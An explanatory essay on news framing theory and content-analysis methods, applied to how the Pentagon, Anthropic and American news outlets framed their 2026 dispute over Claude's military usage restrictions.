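# How news coverage frames disputes between AI developers and national governments

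## What a news frame is and how researchers measure it

News framing is how journalists use selection and emphasis to present an event as one kind of story rather than another. One newspaper can report a Ku Klux Klan rally as a free-speech story, about whether people with hateful views have the same right to demonstrate as anyone else. Another can report it as a public-safety story, about whether the police can keep the marchers and their opponents apart. Both may correctly give the same time, place and crowd size. Chong and Druckman (2007) use this example in *A Theory of Framing and Opinion Formation in Competitive Elite Environments* and note that citizens' opinions of such a rally may depend on which frame political elites promote.

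Journalists face a similar choice when they cover disputes between technology companies and the US government. *Clipper Meets Apple vs. FBI* (Schulze, 2017) compares two disputes over encryption. The first began on April 16, 1993, when the White House announced the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls but left the government a copy of the key. The second began on February 16, 2016, when a magistrate ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock an iPhone. The conflicts between the AI developer Anthropic and the US defense department date from 2026. The argument over export controls on chips and AI models is more diffuse and has no single starting date.

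Scholars use the word "frame" loosely, and de Vreese and Lecheler acknowledge in *Framing Theory* that there is no agreed definition. Robert Entman's definition, in *Framing* (1993), suits disputes best. He defined framing as selecting parts of a situation, as someone perceives it, and making them more "salient" in a text, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. The selection promotes up to four things: a definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgment and a remedy. Entman's example was the cold-war frame in American foreign news, in which a civil war abroad was the problem, communist rebels were its cause, the moral judgment was that they were atheistic aggressors, and American support for the other side was the remedy.

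Archetti (2008), in *Unamerican Views*, applied the same four functions to President Bush's statements after the attacks of September 11, 2001. That evening Bush described a terrorist act (the problem) by evil people (the judgment) who hated freedom (the cause), and called for a war on terrorism (the remedy). Eight days later he described the problem as a crime, and the remedy had expanded to include a coalition of countries and the freezing of terrorists' money. The cause and the judgment had hardly changed. A researcher who recorded only "terrorism frame" on both dates would have missed the changes in the problem and the remedy.

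Not every report contains all four parts of a frame. A single sentence can contain several of them, though many sentences contain none. What a report omits is also part of its frame. According to Entman, American leaders before the Gulf War of 1991 argued over whether to attack Iraq soon or give sanctions more time, and tacitly agreed not to argue for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. A reporter could quote both camps fairly and still present readers with only two remedies.

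### Emphasis, equivalency and agenda-setting

The Klan rally example shows emphasis framing because one version raises free speech and the other raises safety. Equivalency framing keeps the information constant and changes the wording. In *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, Brugman (2025) gives the example of a policy that two-thirds of voters support, which a journalist can also describe as one that one-third oppose.

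The best-known demonstration is an experiment by the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, which Entman retells. Participants chose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One program would save 200 people for certain, and the other offered a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. With that wording, 72 percent chose the certain option. Other participants read about the same two programs in terms of deaths. Only 22 percent of them chose the certain option, which was now described as 400 people dying.

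Emphasis can change which policy most people support. Entman quotes Sniderman, Brody and Tetlock's finding that most people supported the rights of those with AIDS when a survey question stressed civil liberties, and that most supported mandatory testing when the question stressed public health.

Some communication scholars would nevertheless prefer to study only equivalency framing. According to Brugman, they object that emphasis framing overlaps with agenda-setting, the influence of coverage on which issues people consider important. Twenty front-page stories about a company's quarrel with a ministry will set the agenda by making the quarrel seem important, whichever side they blame. If all twenty dwell on surveillance, they are harder to classify, because they draw attention to surveillance and also imply that the quarrel is about it. Readers who then turn against the ministry may have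 been persuaded by that interpretation, or they may just have learned something new about surveillance.

The defense of emphasis frames is that politicians and journalists mostly use them. People in a public argument seldom restate identical facts in other words; they pick the facts that help their side. Equivalency frames also convey some information beyond the shared facts, since a speaker who mentions the two-thirds in favor hints at support. In a 2018 review by Brugman and a colleague, about nine in ten of the frames in political framing experiments were emphasis frames. The frames in a dispute between a government and an AI company are also nearly all emphasis frames, so anyone who claims that a frame changed opinion has to allow for the effect of new information.

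### Sponsors, officials and threats

Journalists rarely develop a frame on their own. A frame sponsor is a person or organization that promotes a frame to journalists, such as a ministry that briefs reporters or a company whose chief executive gives interviews. Entman saw political news as a contest among such sponsors, and called the frame in a news text "the imprint of power".

The idea is weakest when researchers try to infer a frame's sponsor from the text. Entman acknowledged that communicators frame unconsciously as well as deliberately, and that they draw on frames common to the whole culture. A reporter who writes about surveillance may have taken the theme from a company's statement or from decades of stories about wiretaps. Matching language is decent evidence of sponsorship only when the phrase is distinctive and the sponsor used it first.

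Indexing theory describes the advantage that officials have over other sponsors. In *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States*, Bennett (1990) proposed that journalists keep the range of views in news and editorials within the range that influential officials express. He argued that people outside government are included mainly when their opinions match ones already circulating inside it. He tested this on *New York Times* coverage from January 1983 to mid-October 1986 of US funding for the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. Of 889 opinions in the news stories, 604 came from US government sources and 139 from Americans outside government. Across 17 periods, opposition on the paper's opinion pages rose and fell with reported opposition in Congress. The correlation was 0.63 on one measure and 0.76 on another, where 1 would be perfect.

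The hardest test came in 1986, when the White House campaigned against vulnerable members of Congress as soft on communism and the opposition bloc in the House gave way. Congressional opposition fell from 19 percent of all opinions in the news to 5 percent. Opposition on the opinion pages also fell to the bottom of its earlier range, although the public had not changed its mind and an average of almost 60 percent in the Harris poll opposed the policy. Bennett took this as a sign that the newspaper followed Congress rather than its own politics or its readers.

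Television coverage of the Gulf crisis of 1990–1991 fits the indexing hypothesis badly. *When News Norms Collide, Follow the Lead* (Althaus, 2003) found that sources outside American government produced far more of the criticism on the evening news than domestic political leaders did, and that official criticism could rise or fall without a similar change in coverage. *Revising the Indexing Hypothesis* (Althaus et al., 1996), a study of an earlier crisis with Libya, noted that journalists seemed to seek out foreign sources for views that contradicted the dominant policy.

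Archetti also points out that some researchers count voices while others count themes or the ratio of positive to negative coverage, so whether a study finds indexing can depend partly on the measure it uses. After comparing coverage of September 11 and its aftermath in leading newspapers in the United States, Italy, France and Pakistan, she concluded that the theory does not work outside the United States. National interest, journalistic culture and each paper's editorial policy explain more of the coverage elsewhere. The theory is still worth testing in disputes between the US government and a company, where it predicts that the company's case will get more coverage once legislators or judges take it up, and less if officials unite against it.

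Securitization is a theory about claims that something threatens survival. It comes from the Copenhagen School, a group that included Ole Wæver, Barry Buzan and other scholars at a peace-research institute in Copenhagen. Baele and Thomson describe the process in *Securitization Theory*. A speaker with some authority, often a political leader, describes an issue as an existential threat to something the audience values, such as the state or its citizens, and asks for extraordinary measures. If the audience accepts both the threat and the measures, the issue moves outside ordinary politics, and leaders can do things that would normally be unacceptable. Otherwise, the attempt fails. Wæver treated the speaker's statement as a speech act, meaning an utterance that changes something in the world, as "I do" does at a wedding.

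Schulze uses the theory to study encryption, where the extraordinary measure is exceptional access, a built-in way for the state to read encrypted data. A national-security frame is a looser concept. A report about foreign hackers that ends with a call for better software uses the frame even though nobody in it asks for emergency powers.

In *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, McDonald (2008) argues that securitization theory is too narrow. It concentrates on speech by dominant figures, so it misses images and bureaucratic routine. Its focus on the moment of speech also leaves out ideas of danger that build up over years. Finally, it reduces security to naming threats and ignores a community's positive ideas of what it wants to protect. The first objection matters for disputes with companies, because an agency can treat a supplier as a danger by putting it on a restricted list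 without any speech, which is hard to fit into the original theory. McDonald adds that the Copenhagen scholars say too little about the audience to explain why people accept some accounts of a threat and not others.

### Six frames for disputes between companies and governments

Six frames cover most of the ways a journalist can present such a dispute. They differ in the problem they define, the culprit they imply and the remedy they suggest.

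| Frame | Problem | Culprit | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience | A company has not complied with a lawful government demand | The company | Compliance, under a court order if necessary |
| Arrogance | Unelected executives put their judgment above that of the state | The executives | Leave the decision to elected officials |
| Civil-liberties | Citizens face surveillance or other abuse of state power | The government or one of its agencies | Legal limits on the state, or refusal by the company |
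| National-security | The country faces a threat and lacks the means to meet it | An enemy, or whoever withholds the means | Provide the tools or powers |
| Retaliation | A government punishes a company for disagreeing with it | The officials behind the punishment | Withdraw the punishment, or ask a court to block it |
| Strategy | One side is losing or has misplayed its hand | Whoever made the tactical error | Better tactics; the policy question stays in the background |

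The obedience and arrogance frames both count against the company, but they rest on different arguments. A company can look arrogant while obeying every law, and coverage of a small, little-known firm that breaks one may never mention arrogance. Either side can use the national-security frame. In the encryption disputes, officials warned about criminals and terrorists, while critics warned that foreign states could steal the means of access.

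The strategy frame is close to what Brugman calls the game frame, which she classes as generic because it fits any political contest. Researchers can therefore easily compare its use across decades. For the same reason, a high count of strategy stories is weak evidence of which policy the coverage favored.

One article can carry several frames. For example, a report might use the obedience frame in its headline, "AI firm defies ministry", then quote a minister complaining about billionaires nobody elected in the second paragraph (arrogance), a privacy lawyer worried about surveillance in the ninth (civil liberties), and an analyst guessing who will back down first at the end (strategy). A reader who stops at the headline sees only the obedience frame. Placement and repetition both affect salience, and Entman warned journalists that scattered opposing facts do not amount to a challenge to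 the dominant frame. He also warned researchers that a frame's presence in a text does not guarantee that it influences readers.

### How researchers count frames

Content analysis means sorting a defined set of texts by fixed rules and counting the results. Researchers first choose a sample. Bennett used all 2,148 news articles and editorials listed under "Nicaragua" in the *New York Times Index* for the period he studied. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, began with 48,201 articles from 12 English-language news organizations, published between January 2022 and September 2024 and containing "AI" or "artificial intelligence". Many mentioned the subject only in passing, and in some "AI" stood for Air India. The researchers cut the set to 8,924 with an automated filter they had tested against 100 hand-labeled articles.

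The search terms researchers use to collect articles can determine the result before anyone reads the articles. A search for "defies", for example, will return many stories that frame a dispute as a question of whether the developer obeys the government.

The next step is to write a codebook, the rules for sorting coverage into frames. It defines the unit to be sorted, such as a headline, a paragraph or a whole article, and lists the evidence that counts for each frame. Entman's list of evidence includes keywords, stock phrases, stereotyped images and the choice of sources. A sensible rule for the retaliation frame would require the text to connect a government penalty with the company's disagreement; the word "punish" alone would not be enough. Because an article can carry several frames, the codebook needs either a separate yes or no for each frame or a rule for picking the dominant one.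 The two approaches give different percentages, so readers need to know which one a study used.

Two people then code the same texts independently. Bennett's two coders first decided whether each item voiced an opinion on contra policy, and agreed in 98 percent of cases. They then recorded who voiced the opinion and whether it was for, against or divided, with a reliability of 0.94. Bennett attributed the high figure to the simple categories. Frames are usually harder to code than support and opposition, so reliability is normally lower.

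Raw agreement flatters coders, since two people who ticked boxes at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 headlines carries the obedience frame, and they agree on 80. If each of them finds the frame in half the headlines, chance alone would have them both answer yes on 25 and both answer no on 25, which makes chance agreement 50 percent. Then:

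kappa = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

The coders have covered 60 percent of the distance between chance and perfect agreement, a result that researchers commonly call moderate.

When a frame is rare, the same 80 agreements can be worthless. If each coder finds the retaliation frame in 10 headlines, but never in the same ones, they still agree on 80 headlines, all of which lack the frame. Chance agreement is now 82 percent, and kappa falls to about −0.11, slightly worse than guessing. Even a high kappa shows only that two people applied the rules alike, and the rules may have been poor.

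Language models can read the stories in place of human coders. Piper and Pearman had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash extract each story's moral, a concept close to the frame, and keywords for that moral. Human annotators judged 96 percent of one model's keywords and 82 percent of the other's at least moderately relevant. But the two models' lists of the ten most common keywords overlapped only weakly, scoring 0.32 on a scale that runs to 1, so studies that use a language model need a second coder just as studies with human coders do.

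Sentiment analysis is a cheaper method, in which software scores each text as positive, neutral or negative. In a dispute, the score doesn't show who is blamed. The headlines "Firm defies lawful order" and "Ministry punishes firm for dissent" are both negative, but they blame opposite sides and imply opposite remedies. Entman objected to the same practice among human coders, who often totaled positive and negative messages as if all were equally prominent and influential.

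Piper and Pearman found that North American articles about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral than articles from China, India and the Middle East. When they adjusted for sentiment, the gap shrank to 5.0 points. Much of what looked like special worry about AI therefore went along with a gloomier style of news in general. Using their model, they estimated a 33.1 percent chance of a negative tone in North American articles about AI, compared with 40.8 percent in North American articles about other topics. Tone does not account for the remaining 5.0-point difference in the stories' morals.

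## How the Pentagon and Anthropic each described their dispute

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over one contract term. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop all its restrictions and let the military use Claude for "all lawful purposes", or "all lawful uses" in some versions. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions, its red lines.

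The fullest record of what followed is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued on August 27 in Anthropic's lawsuit against the government. She ruled mostly for Anthropic, but she drew the chronology largely from undisputed facts.

### The argument on each side

The Pentagon's case rests on democratic authority. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws that limit the military, and courts enforce them. A company isn't accountable to those voters, so if it can attach its own conditions to a military tool, it makes policy that nobody elected it to make. The problem grows as the military becomes more dependent on the tool. *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (Metz, 2026) notes that until early 2026 Anthropic was the only company that had supplied AI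 for the Pentagon's classified systems.

The Pentagon also made the practical objection that words such as "surveillance" and "autonomous" are imprecise, so somebody has to rule on borderline cases, perhaps during an attack. In early December 2025, Emil Michael, the undersecretary of defense who led the talks, discussed one such hypothetical case with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in which hypersonic missiles were flying toward US soil and Anthropic's models could help stop them. Amodei's answer outraged Michael, according to *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026). Michael later declared in court that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon on December 4 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line.

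In a CBS interview quoted in Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026), he also argued that federal law and Pentagon policy already barred the use of AI for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. On that view, the red lines added no protection and only gave a company the right to interpret them.

Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and can choose another supplier, and he repeatedly offered to help it switch. But Anthropic's position was that a company that knows how its product fails has good reason to refuse uses in which failure could kill people. On surveillance, it argued that the law has not kept up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine those scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, for millions of people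 at once, so a promise to obey the law does not rule out such surveillance. Anthropic also said that, to its knowledge, the red lines had never affected a single government mission.

Both arguments are incomplete. If the law already prohibited both uses, the Pentagon would have lost little by writing the prohibitions into the contract. Its real objection was to letting a supplier set any limits. Anthropic's argument that its models are too unreliable will no longer hold once they improve. Amodei himself wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical" to national defense, so someone would eventually have to decide that Claude was good enough. If Anthropic makes that decision, the Pentagon's complaint about a corporate veto has some merit. Neither argument establishes whether the government may punish a supplier for refusing, beyond taking its business elsewhere.

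### From "woke AI" to an ultimatum

The Trump administration and Anthropic were on poor terms before the contract talks stalled. Amodei had urged associates to vote for Kamala Harris in 2024. In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused the company of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, denounced "woke AI" while announcing that the military would adopt Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI. News reports identified Anthropic as the target of the remark.

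Hegseth also issued a memorandum on January 9 requiring "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon contract for AI services. The requirement appeared under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". He said the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". Amodei was also campaigning, and in a long essay published that month he warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism" and called for "bright red lines" within democracies. He discussed the same theme in a *New York Times* interview on February 12.

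The two men met on February 24. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, gave an account of the meeting that the government did not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon's other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He drew a comparison to Boeing, which has no say in how the military flies its aircraft. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise, the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the military, the military's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, it might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government compel production, on the ground that Claude was essential to national security.

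Both sides argued their case in public on February 26. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, called its request "simple" and "common-sense" and wrote that the department would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions" (Salcedo, *Pentagon’s Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense*, 2026).

Amodei's reply, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), opens with a sentence about using AI to defend the United States and defeat "our autocratic adversaries". He then listed Claude's military uses, from intelligence analysis to operational planning, and wrote that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He turned to the red lines only after making these points. He wrote that mass domestic surveillance was "incompatible with democratic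 values", and that current models were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and would put American troops and civilians at risk. He called Hegseth's two threats contradictory, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it. Headlines picked up a sentence from near the end: "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request".

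Nolan wrote in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’* (2026) that Michael answered on X by calling Amodei "a liar" with a "God complex" who wanted to control the military personally. Michael was milder on CBS the same evening, saying that "you have to trust your military to do the right thing". Anthropic told Nolan that the Pentagon's latest contract language had made "virtually no progress" because it included "legalese" that would let the military disregard the safeguards at will.

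### The ban and OpenAI's deal

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted that the country would never let a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" dictate how its military fights. He accused Anthropic of putting American lives at risk and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal". He wrote that its true aim was to "seize veto power" over military operations, which belonged to the president and the American people, not "unelected tech executives". He directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and declared that no military contractor could do any business with it. Axios's *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) reports, citing a source,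 that Michael was on the phone offering Anthropic a deal as Hegseth posted.

In its response that evening, *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Anthropic added that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position. It said the designation would set a dangerous precedent for "any American company that negotiates with the government" and promised to sue.

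Competitors also commented, and all of them stood to gain from Anthropic's removal. Musk wrote that "Anthropic hates Western Civilization". PBS reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that morning that he shared the red lines, and told CNBC that he mostly trusted Anthropic and thought it really cared about safety. Within hours OpenAI had its own agreement to supply AI for classified systems.

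OpenAI explained the deal the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The company claimed three red lines, Anthropic's two plus a ban on high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit". It said the deal had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's. It also said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company and had told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk.

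But the contract language OpenAI published allows use for "all lawful purposes". The ban on directing autonomous weapons applies only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so it adds little to rules the Pentagon already has and could rewrite. OpenAI answered that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today. However, in the published clauses, only the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has a date that would fix which version applies.

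OpenAI relied more on technical controls. It would run its models only in the cloud, whereas an autonomous weapon would need one on board. It would also keep full control of its safety software and involve its own security-cleared staff. Anthropic's limits were purely contractual, and it could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the Pentagon used Claude. If OpenAI's controls work as described, it has more power to block a military use than Anthropic had, which is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's argument that no supplier may hold a veto.

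Critics objected most to the surveillance clause, which covered only "private information". That arguably left out location histories and browsing records that the government buys from data brokers, the same records Amodei had written about on February 26. On March 2 OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed to an amendment, which Axios described in *Scoop* (2026). The new text says the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, and names commercially acquired data. OpenAI added that the Pentagon had affirmed its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement.

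The amendment closed the most obvious loophole, but "intentionally" and "consistent with applicable laws" are still open to dispute. The Intercept (2026) wrote that a week of muddled messaging had raised more questions about OpenAI's willingness to do the government's bidding. Altman admitted that the rushed Friday announcement "looked opportunistic and sloppy". A Pentagon official told Axios that the new wording proved the fight with Anthropic "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place", and blamed Anthropic's "personal vendettas". The wording supports at least as well the reading that the Pentagon could accept an explicit limit on surveillance, at least from a supplier that had first accepted "all lawful purposes".

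### From the designation to the end of use

The formal letter reached Anthropic on March 4 and was much narrower than Hegseth's post. It excluded the company's products from purchases for national-security systems but did not stop contractors from using Claude in unrelated work. Amodei stressed the difference the next day in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026). He also promised to supply the military at nominal cost during the transition, and wrote that Anthropic had "much more in common" with the Pentagon than differences. Trump was less conciliatory, telling Politico, "I fired [them] like dogs, because they shouldn't have done that" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2026). The Pentagon again denied that it had planned either of the forbidden uses.

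Anthropic's relations with the White House then improved, but its dispute with the Pentagon continued. In April Amodei had what Anthropic called "productive and constructive" talks with senior White House officials about Mythos, its new model, and a separate clash over a June export order ended within weeks. But in September Michael posted that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk, the Milwaukee Sun reported in *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) that the Pentagon was about to finish moving its classified AI work to other suppliers. On September 25, a month after Lin had ruled against the blacklisting, an appeals court upheld it, Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). By early October the Pentagon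 had told the press that it no longer used Anthropic's products, even in Maven, the military data system built by the contractor Palantir.

### The frames behind the phrases

Most of these phrases fit one of the six frames.

| Words | Speaker | Frame |
|---|---|---|
| "Woke AI" | Hegseth | Arrogance, loosely |
| Comparison with Boeing aircraft | Hegseth | Obedience |
| A "simple", "common-sense" request | Parnell | Obedience |
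| "God complex" | Michael | Arrogance |
| "Unelected tech executives" | Hegseth | Arrogance |
| American lives at risk | Trump | National-security |
| "Cannot in good conscience accede" | Amodei | Obedience, with the moral judgment reversed |
| "Not reliable enough" for autonomous weapons | Amodei | National-security |
| Defending the country against autocratic adversaries | Amodei | National-security |
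| "Incompatible with democratic values" | Amodei | Civil-liberties |
| "Intimidation or punishment" | Anthropic | Retaliation |
| "Opportunistic and sloppy" | Altman | Strategy |

In his best-known sentence, Amodei accepts the obedience frame's definition of the problem and disputes only who is right, which makes the sentence hard to classify. A newspaper that put it in a headline could make Anthropic look principled or defiant, depending on the reader. "Woke AI" is also hard to classify, because it places the company in a political camp, which none of the six frames captures. The arrogance frame comes nearest, since Hegseth complained that the company was imposing its ideology on the military, but a content analysis with only these categories would miss the partisanship.

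Both sides framed the dispute as a matter of national security but proposed opposite remedies. Trump described Anthropic as a supplier that endangered soldiers by restricting what they could do, and said the government had to remove it. Amodei saw the danger in putting unreliable software in a weapon, so he wanted the Pentagon to keep Claude with its safeguards. His appeals to patriotism also helped counter the portrayal of Anthropic as arrogant, because a company that had turned down Chinese money and served on classified networks was harder to portray as an enemy of the military.

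The government's definition of the problem changed faster than Anthropic's. On February 26, Parnell described a contractor that would not agree to a simple request. By the next evening, Hegseth described a risk to national security, although nothing about the model had changed. This resembles what the Copenhagen School called securitization, because a leader announced the threat and the exceptional measure together. The written justification followed in a four-page memo by Michael, dated March 2, which warned of "a black box controlled by a hostile party" that Anthropic might alter or disable during a war. In court, the government later backed away from the claim that Anthropic could access deployed models.

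Anthropic used that sequence of events to frame the dispute as retaliation. Trump's "fired like dogs" remark helped that framing because it links a penalty to the company's refusal, although Trump meant it as a boast.

### What Michael and Amodei wrote to each other

A court filing on June 30 made public the emails between the two negotiators from December 4, 2025, to March 4, 2026. The first press account was Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban's *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic’s Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (2026). The emails leave out what the men said in meetings and by phone, and both had reason to write carefully. Both also had interests at stake, since Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if the penalties stood in full, and Michael owned stock in its competitor xAI, as Dellinger pointed out in *Read the Tense Emails Between the Pentagon (Former Uber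 Exec) and Anthropic* (2026).

Amodei's position was the same in private as in public, but he argued for it differently. In a January 15 email, he offered his proposals with "tremendous respect and deference" for the Pentagon's expertise and based them on how the models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes". Even on surveillance, Anthropic made a partly technical case to the Pentagon, warning that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The public statement of February 26 omits that point and presents surveillance as a question of liberty and democratic values. On February 15, Amodei was still treating the dispute as partly a misunderstanding, writing that some of Anthropic's intent "may have gotten lost in the back and forth on legal language". Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026) reproduces that message.

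Michael's emails were blunt but much milder than the "God complex" posts. He called Amodei's limits "just not workable" and offered "one more chance to align on core principles". When Amodei tried to separate defensive from offensive uses, Michael replied that "there is no distinction in our world" between the two kinds of weapon. He asked Anthropic to trust the Pentagon and its principle of lawful use, an argument he later repeated on CBS. The emails do not foreshadow the charge that Anthropic was a security danger. Lin found no discussion in the record of a supply-chain risk, or of Anthropic being untrustworthy, until after the talks had become public.

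The emails are also relevant to the claim that the fight was never about surveillance. Amodei told Michael that "all lawful uses" was not enough because US law permits some domestic surveillance, and the day before the designation he objected that the Pentagon's draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines". The anonymous source who told Axios about the last-minute phone call said the deal on offer would have required Anthropic to allow analysis of Americans' location, browsing and financial data bought from brokers. Although that account comes from a single source, it and the emails together suggest that surveillance was a real point of disagreement, whether or not the Pentagon planned to carry it out.

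The evidence on the veto is more mixed. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "not second-guessing" how the Pentagon runs its operations, and Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any control beyond its usage policy. Michael's account of the December 4 meeting suggests how that policy could still have felt like a veto to the people who would have to make the call. Even if a supplier sees its offer to grant exceptions as flexible, the customer still has to ask permission.

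Private and public statements differed most after the designation. On the morning of March 4, after the formal determination had been signed, Michael sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Fortune (2026) reported that after Amodei mentioned productive talks in his March 5 statement, Michael posted that there was no active negotiation with Anthropic. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that people at Anthropic and around Amodei believed they had been "within inches of a deal".

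Amodei was harsher inside the company than in public. In a message to employees on February 27, which leaked on March 4, he called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying "straight up lies". He told staff that the Pentagon disfavored Anthropic because it had not supported Trump, had backed AI regulation and had held to its red lines. His public statement on February 26 had not mentioned Trump. On March 5 he apologized for the message's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views.

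## How American news outlets covered the dispute

American coverage is easiest to compare around two events that many outlets wrote about within hours, the Pentagon's deadline in late February 2026 and Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic on August 27. In February the outcome was open and both sides were courting reporters. By August the court had ruled, in language that was easy to quote. Outlets' political leanings explain some of the differences in coverage, but whether a piece was news or opinion often mattered more. Some outlets that seem to agree were running the same article.

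### Left, center and right before the deadline

The company AllSides rates outlets by political leaning and publishes roundups with one story each from the left, center and right. Its staff chose stories from Bloomberg, Newsweek and the Washington Times for *Anthropic Faced With DOD Ultimatum Over Government Usage*, dated February 26, 2026.

Bloomberg's headline described a "showdown", and its article opened with the hypothetical scenario that a senior defense official had put to Amodei, whom it called "safety-conscious". Newsweek wrote of an "increasingly ugly feud" that had drawn attention to the ethics of military AI. The Washington Times piece complained that Anthropic's executives were questioning military uses of AI "instead of relishing their role" in the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. An opinion writer for the same paper used a nearly pure version of the arrogance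 frame, accusing Silicon Valley executives of seeking "control over lawful military missions".

AllSides matched a news article from the left with opinion pieces from the center and right. Opinion writers are supposed to take sides, so the selection could mislead readers into concluding that the right was hostile to Anthropic while the left and center were merely curious. Bloomberg's editorial board also published a piece that day, *Anthropic and the Pentagon Need Real Alignment on AI* (2026). It treated the rupture as a new kind of contracting problem and opened without casting anyone as the villain, so it fits none of the six frames well.

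Right-leaning outlets also differed among themselves. Just the News quoted an unnamed source who said that Claude was "not immune to hallucinations" and could make lethal mistakes, the same argument Anthropic made about reliability. Breitbart, which AllSides places further right, described defense officials as torn between penalizing the company and admitting they depended on Claude.

AllSides' news summary wrongly describes the supply-chain-risk designation as part of the Defense Production Act. Hegseth had made two threats under separate laws. Reuters' *US judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklisting* (2026) traces the designation to an obscure procurement statute meant to protect military systems from foreign sabotage. Readers who thought both threats came from one law would have had trouble seeing why Amodei called them contradictory.

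Small changes of wording could also shift a frame. On the morning of the deadline, Fortune carried an Associated Press story by Toropin and O'Brien (2026), *Dario Amodei says he 'cannot in good conscience' bow to Pentagon's demands*. The headline quotes four of Amodei's words but replaces his verb, "accede", with "bow". "Bow" implies submission rather than just agreement, so it makes the refusal sound braver and the Pentagon more overbearing, although the story is still about whether the company will comply.

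Other frames became more common once the government had acted. On March 10 The Hill used the civil-liberties frame in a story that AOL and Yahoo also carried, according to NJIT's list of press mentions (*Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears*, 2026). In the technology site Techdirt's *Anthropic's Statement To The 'Department Of War' Reads Like A Hostage Note* (2026), Mike Masnick used the retaliation frame but also criticized Anthropic. He wrote that the administration was trying to destroy the company, and that Amodei's conciliatory statement of March 5 would once have counted as "deeply alarming corporate groveling".

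### "Knows better than the Pentagon"

On the evening of February 27, hours after Hegseth's announcement, the CBS correspondent Jo Ling Kent interviewed Amodei. CBS News published the interview as *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Kent began by asking why he would not release Claude to the government without restrictions. Later she asked why a private company should have more say than the Pentagon over military AI, and why Americans should trust a chief executive instead of the federal government. Then she asked, "Do you think that Anthropic knows better than the Pentagon here?"

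That question sums up the arrogance frame in one sentence. It makes the dispute about whose judgment is better, and either direct answer would hurt the executive. If he said yes, he would confirm that he thinks he is wiser than the military, though no one elected him. If he said no, he would have no obvious reason to refuse the military's terms. The question also treats two kinds of knowledge as one, since the Pentagon knows more about war and Anthropic knows more about how Claude fails.

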